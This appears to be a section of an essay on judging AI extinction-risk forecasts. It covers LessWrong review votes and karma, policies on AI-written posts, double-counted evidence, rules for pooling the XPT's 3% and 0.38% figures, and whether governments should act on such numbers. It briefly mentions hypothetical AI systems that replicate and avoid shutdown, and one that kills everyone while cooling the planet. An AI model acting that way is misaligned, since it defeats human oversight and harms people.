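LessWrong has a partial remedy for the effect of lucky early votes. Every winter, its users review the previous year's posts, when each is between one and two years old. LessWrong says the delay gives the initial excitement time to fade and flaws time to surface. Users nominate posts with preliminary votes, write reviews and then hold a final vote.

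Most LessWrong posts are never reassessed. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that users published 5,330 posts in 2022, and 89% of them got no preliminary vote in the review. Of the 579 that did, 363 got the two votes needed for the review stage, and 168 got a review and so reached the final vote. People can nominate only posts they have read, and they are more likely to have read those that had high karma at the start.

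LessWrong's review of posts from 2019 had 88 voters. Of these, 61 had at least 1,000 karma, and the moderators gave them more weight when choosing posts for a set of books. The voters gave first place to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, an essay on how AI could go wrong. They had been able to think about the essay for more than a year, so their endorsement was a considered one. But many of them probably belonged to the audience that had liked it originally, so the review didn't bring in a fresh set of judges.

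One user found a correlation of 0.36 between posts' karma and their votes in the first review, or 0.43 after excluding one post that people had marked down because of its author. Karma thus accounted for only 13% to 18% of the variation in the review votes. The link seemed to weaken above about 150 karma, which another user took as a weak sign that some very popular posts had gained votes just by being popular. A similar comparison for the EA Forum's review of its first decade found a correlation of 0.47.

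These figures suggest that people reorder the posts considerably on reflection but don't overturn their first impressions. Karma is probably more reliable than the figures indicate, because somebody thought nearly every post in a review was worth nominating. If the bad posts had been included, it would have been easier to tell them apart from the good ones by their karma.

A review held a year after publication can show that an essay misread a benchmark or predicted a product that never arrived, but a year is too short to test a claim about 2100. For such claims, the review amounts to a second, more careful measure of approval.

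### Karma compared with a forecaster's ranking

Metaculus scores forecasters by comparing their predictions with what happens. If a forecaster gives something a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, she gets a bad score for that question, even if other users admired her reasoning. LessWrong karma changes only when users vote, so if she had made the same prediction in a popular post there, she would keep the karma unless readers came back to change their votes. When Christiano lost his bet with Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad, neither man's karma changed automatically.

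Rankings based on total points favour people who answer many questions, and even a high rank earned through accuracy is weak evidence that someone can judge rare catastrophes well. But a forecaster's ranking can at least provide evidence against the community's opinion of her.

LessWrong also combines votes on posts about almost any topic into one karma total, even though knowledge of one subject may not carry over to another. Someone who earned 10,000 karma with essays on psychology has a nine-point strong vote in a dispute about computer chips, while the vote of a newcomer who designs chips, and may know more about them, counts for one point. The Alignment Forum's separate score reduces this problem but still combines very different specialities. A reader can get around the problem by checking what a user's popular posts were about.

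Reputation scores can also reward people for stating the number their community expects. Members of these communities often quote their p(doom), meaning their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Since nobody can score the number for accuracy, the main reward for stating it is other people's approval. A high figure can become a way to show membership among the worried, as a tiny one can among sceptics. It is hard to know how common this is, because a sincere 20% looks the same as one stated to fit in. People may be stating a number to fit in if they can't say which premises produce it or what would halve it, or if it stays fixed after they change their minds about something it supposedly depends on, such as when AGI will arrive. Organisers could also compare signed answers with anonymous ones, since people have less reason to show membership when nobody can see who answered.

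### Posts written by AI

Voting works as a filter only if enough people read each post. A long, fluent essay used to take hours to write, which limited the supply and showed that at least one person had thought the subject worth the time. AI systems can now produce one in seconds. If the number of posts doubles while the number of readers stays the same, each post gets half as much scrutiny on average.

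In March 2025, after a rise in posts that looked machine-written, LessWrong adopted a policy on AI-written text. Authors could use AI as an assistant, but had to add significant value, verify every claim and vouch for the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. The site later barred first-time writers from using any AI text. AI agents could post only if a human vouched for the content. An agent with little-known information could publish without a human if it had good reason to think this would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

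Upvotes alone might not have kept such text out. A commenter on the policy pointed to an article that had more than 70 upvotes on the site Hacker News, though he considered it blatantly AI-written and empty. A moderator added that AI text had become much harder to recognise in the previous month or two.

By 2026 LessWrong's moderators had concluded that the site's policy on AI writing was in effect a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. The site replaced it with a labelling rule. Text that an AI wrote or substantially edited must now go in a marked block that names the model, even if a person revised it afterwards. Using AI for light editing or research help needs no label. Software rejects posts whose unlabelled text looks too much like AI output, and it now checks posts by established users as well as new ones.

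The moderators' main argument is that readers treat a post as testimony. If an author writes that a result surprised her, this helps readers judge how strong the result is, but only if she really was surprised and the sentence wasn't added by an AI. If an AI did add it, she may find, when readers ask why she is so confident, that she is less confident than the post suggests. This matters a great deal for claims about extinction, where readers often have little to go on except the author's judgement.

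Neel Nanda objected that the rule treated careful work the same as junk. He often dictates a draft, has an AI tidy it in his style, and edits the result. He had written several popular posts with substantial AI help. The moderators checked four of them, found that none would have triggered the detector, and said they were fine. He then suggested that authors could declare that they stood by every word. The moderators refused to rely on this because they had seen many people, including users with high karma, wrongly believe it of their own posts.

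Cohen (2026), the director of SocArXiv, a site where social scientists share papers before peer review, reports that it stopped accepting new papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. The pause was meant to relieve moderators while they wrote a policy, and it exempted some empirical studies of AI in society. It covered theories about the future of AI, regardless of quality or author.

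## Combining the evidence into a verdict

A reader who has run all these checks on the 3% claim still has to combine the results, and she can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose she gives some claim a 1% chance, which is odds of 1 to 99. Two people then confirm it, and each confirmation is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the two worked independently, the odds become

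$$\frac{1}{99}\times 3\times 3=\frac{9}{99}$$

which is a probability of about 8.3%. If the second person copied the first, only one factor of three counts, and the probability is about 2.9%.

Usually the reader doesn't know whether anyone copied. Suppose each of two people, working alone, would confirm a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and there is a 50% chance that the second just repeated the first. Both would then confirm a true claim 48% of the time and a false one 12% of the time. The ratio is 4, compared with 9 if neither copied, so the 50% chance of copying removes most of the value of the second confirmation. The probability that the claim is true rises only to 3.9%.

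### Where the support overlaps

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says there is a broad consensus that misaligned AI poses a serious threat. It cites the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe, a survey of AI researchers, and warnings from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. But Bengio and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the statement, so treating each item as separate evidence counts these three men twice.

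The other checks overlap in the same way. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, commissioned the reviews of his argument, funded the search for cruxes and recommended many of its concerned participants. Kokotajlo and Lifland reviewed Carlsmith's argument and later worked on the *AI 2027* forecasts. Many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism, whose members also vote on the forums where these arguments appear. The sceptical estimates overlap too. All eleven sceptics in the search for cruxes had already given low estimates in the XPT, so their later figure of 0.12% isn't independent confirmation of the superforecasters' 0.38%.

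Some papers also reuse estimates from earlier ones. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario with a 0.38% risk, which it labels "Superforecasters". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) as the gold standard for biological catastrophes, while noting how much the tournament's superforecasters and domain experts disagree. Neither paper adds its own estimate to the XPT's.

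People who form their views independently can still share a bias if the same interest brought them together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event before it began. On average, they gave a 50.5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. In 2023, AI researchers gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5% on nearly the same question. Some of the gap may arise because the audience chose from ranges and answered more than two years later, but much of it probably comes from who decided to attend.

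Giving more weight to people who know the subject doesn't solve this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

### Averaging 3% and 0.38%

After removing the duplicates, the reader still has two very different forecasts from the XPT, the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Their plain average, or arithmetic mean, is 1.69%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used for his headline figure, is

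$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03}{0.97}\times\frac{0.0038}{0.9962}}\approx 0.0109$$

or a probability of about 1.07%.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each rule gives the right answer. The plain average is right when one of several cases applies and nobody knows which. Suppose a statement about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either, the statement has a 55% chance of being true. For extinction, the average is right if one group has judged the risk correctly, the other group's estimate adds no information, and each group is equally likely to be the one that is right.

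*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average on similar grounds and shows that the geometric mean of odds can produce inconsistent probabilities. For example, suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean gives every event 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5% instead of 100%.

The geometric mean also gives extreme forecasts far more influence. The plain average of 3% and David Thorstad's 0.00002% is 1.5%, while the geometric mean is about 0.008%. If Thorstad raised his figure a hundredfold, the plain average would barely change, but the geometric mean would rise tenfold. Whether that sensitivity is useful or harmful depends on whether he has excellent grounds for such a small number.

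The plain average can fail badly too. A commenter on the same post imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in ten. The average is about one in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look worth buying. Another commenter reports that medians and geometric means of odds have consistently beaten plain averages on Metaculus questions. That comparison relied on questions with known outcomes, so it cannot be repeated for extinction.

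The conditions that Tammet and colleagues give for the geometric mean don't fit the XPT well. The geometric mean is right if both groups have exactly the same evidence, but then two well-calibrated groups would agree. It is also right if both groups started from 50% and exaggerated so much that their stated odds are the square of the odds their evidence justified. In that case, the experts should have forecast 15% instead of 3%, and the superforecasters 5.8% instead of 0.38%, which hardly anyone believes. The better defence of the geometric mean is that it has worked on other questions.

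A third rule multiplies the odds. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, argue for it because the order in which someone reads two opinions shouldn't affect her conclusion. For forecasts of 40% and 80%, it gives 73% instead of 60%. Multiplying is right if both forecasters started from a 50% chance and then found independent evidence. If they shared some other starting probability *π*, both forecasts already include it, and the reader must take it out once:

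$$\text{combined odds}=o_1\times o_2\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

where *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the odds from the two forecasts. For the XPT's two figures, a starting probability of 10% gives a combined risk of 0.11%, 1% gives 1.15%, and 0.1% gives 10.5%. The last result is higher than either forecast because both groups would have found evidence that raised the risk above 0.1%. But the experts and superforecasters had no agreed starting point, and they had read many of the same arguments, so this rule isn't suitable either.

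Choosing the wrong rule for combining forecasts can make the result less accurate. In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, averaging forecasts based on independent evidence lost about a fifth of the achievable score. Multiplying the odds when only one forecast applied did worse than always answering 50%. Tammet and colleagues also proved that averaging, the geometric mean and simple multiplication always give the same answer on whether an event is more likely than not. But the rules can give different answers on whether a risk exceeds 1%, and that kind of question matters for extinction.

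A reader can also use a range of probabilities, such as 0.38% to 3%, instead of a single number. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of such methods, covers this approach, called imprecise probabilities.

### A verdict on the 3%

The plain average is the most defensible way to combine the XPT's two figures, because the main uncertainty is which group to believe. The other checks then matter mostly when they give a reason to believe one group over the other.

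| Check | What it found | Effect on belief | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Coherent, but reviewers' totals ran from 0.00002% to over 77% | Makes the claim worth considering, but supports no particular figure | Evidence on whether tests can reveal power-seeking |
| Numerical models | Effective compute grew faster than Cotra assumed; dates still rest on judgement | Slightly up | A long stall in AI progress |
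| Track records | Superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did; accuracy showed no link with extinction forecasts | Slightly towards the experts | XPT questions that resolve in 2030 |
| Early tests | AI won Olympiad gold sooner than most forecasters expected | Hardly any | A finding that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown |
| Expert forecasts | 3% from experts, 0.38% from superforecasters | Sets the starting range | New forecasts from experts who answer in odds |
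| Markets | Interest rates can't reveal a 3% risk by 2100 | None | Very high long-term real interest rates |
| Review and endorsement | Critics found errors in timeline models; signatories gave no number | None | Independent tests of the main premises |
| Forum votes | Readers' approval | None | Votes that outcomes could later correct |

Suppose the reader first gives each group an even chance of being right, so that her estimate is 1.69%. The faster progress and the superforecasters' larger errors on AI then persuade her to raise the experts' chance to 60%. Her estimate becomes

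$$0.6\times 3\%+0.4\times 0.38\%\approx 1.95\%$$

or about 2%. The 60% is a judgement, but even if she applied the Olympiad result's full 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favour, the answer would be only 2.4%.

The possibility that both groups are badly wrong matters more. If she sees a 5% chance that the true risk is 20%, her estimate rises from 2% to 2.9%, while a 5% chance that the risk is zero lowers it only to 1.9%. Her verdict therefore depends heavily on a possibility for which she has little evidence. If she gives the experts a 10% chance of being right and makes no allowance for a larger risk, she gets 0.6%. If she gives them a 90% chance and also allows a 10% chance of a 20% risk, she gets 4.5%. She could reasonably report "about 2%, but possibly 0.6% or 4.5%", and she has no strong reason to reject the original 3%.

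A third forecast, which seems to support the higher figures, should move her very little. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the average Metaculus forecast in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. That outcome is broader than extinction alone, and Metaculus users could have read the XPT's report.

### Whether governments should use the number

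In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore figures like this 2%. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. But extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases that would give a base rate. People have proposed animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from either about losing control of superintelligent AI.

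A forecaster could also deduce the probability from a reliable theory, as Sherlock Holmes does when he gives himself a two-thirds chance of catching a thief who is searching six busts for a hidden jewel. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop, so the forecaster is left with her own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". When they read the XPT participants' reasons, they found ordinary speculation, such as a scenario in which an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

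Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens companies and users, and it owes them a justification that doesn't depend on a controversial guess. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They also put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which is why they concentrate on reasons forecasts might be too high.

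Defenders of forecasting reply that officials make a judgement about the risk whether or not they write it down. A minister who spends nothing on it has treated it as small. If she calls the risk "negligible", nobody can tell whether she means 1% or one in a million, or whether she ought to change her mind after an alarming event. If she writes down 2%, other people can check whether it fits her other forecasts and whether she revises it when the evidence changes, although they can't score it either.

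Narayanan and Kapoor seem to rely on a number themselves. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They replied that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. But the exchange also supports their complaint that people interpret the same number very differently.

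Planned Obsolescence takes a middle position. It compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are informative, because strict rules protect against bias. Its author worries about extinction from AI, but fears that looser standards of evidence would be more likely to bring vaccine bans than sensible AI regulation. Strict standards are slow, however. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, roughly eighty years before a scientific consensus formed. She doubts that AI will allow that much time, but hopes researchers can agree on enough evidence to justify technical standards before it is too late. The Arrhenius example favours early warnings, since people remember him because he was right.

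Uncertainty about a risk is not evidence of safety. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed that they distrust all forecasts of extinction, yet say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would increase it. They promised to defend the claim in a later essay.

The opposite mistake is to let the size of a disaster make up for a lack of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Suppose a stranger says that a radio signal will bring aliens who kill all eight billion people, and a listener gives him a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. The expected loss is eight lives, which could justify spending millions of dollars to stop the signal, but only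 if the listener has some reason to think that sending it is more dangerous than stopping it.

### A threshold for action

Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss that a precaution would avert and *C* its cost. The precaution is worth taking if

$$pL>C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a government values each life at $1 million and counts only the eight billion people alive today, so extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. A research programme costs $10 billion and would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth. The avoidable loss is $800 trillion, so the programme is worth funding if the probability of extinction is above 0.00125%. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates and both averages are far above that threshold, and only someone like Thorstad would decline to fund the programme.

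If a pause in AI development prevented the same share of extinctions but cost $10 trillion, the threshold would be 1.25%. The plain average of 1.69% would justify the pause, but the geometric mean of 1.07% would not. If the pause prevented only one extinction in twenty, the threshold would double to 2.5%, and the reader's 2% would no longer justify it. The probability is so unstable that the decision depends on the choice of averaging method and a guess about how well the pause would work, even though the formula looks exact.

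Another difficulty is that *p* should be the risk without the precaution, but forecasters usually estimate the risk given the precautions they expect people to take. Another reader of the essay gives the example of asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but they would still need to prepare to deflect them. For AI, it is hard even to define "no precautions", because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. The 2% may therefore be too low to use when deciding whether to abandon precautions that forecasters assumed people would take.

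One response is to avoid absolute probabilities. A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* imagines an impatient decision-maker who wants to know only what would halve the risk. That answer is enough to choose between two ways of reducing the same risk with the same budget, but not enough for a government to decide how large the budget should be.

*The Economics of p(doom)* instead asks how large a risk a well-meaning planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. The planner then needs to know only whether the risk is above or below that limit, which is easier than estimating the risk precisely unless the two are close.

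Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates of the risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who challenged them on uncertainty adds that such policies should also do good if the risk is high. The research programme comes much closer to meeting both conditions than the pause does. A government could fund the research now and announce in advance which findings would make it reconsider a pause, such as evidence that AI systems can replicate and avoid shutdown.
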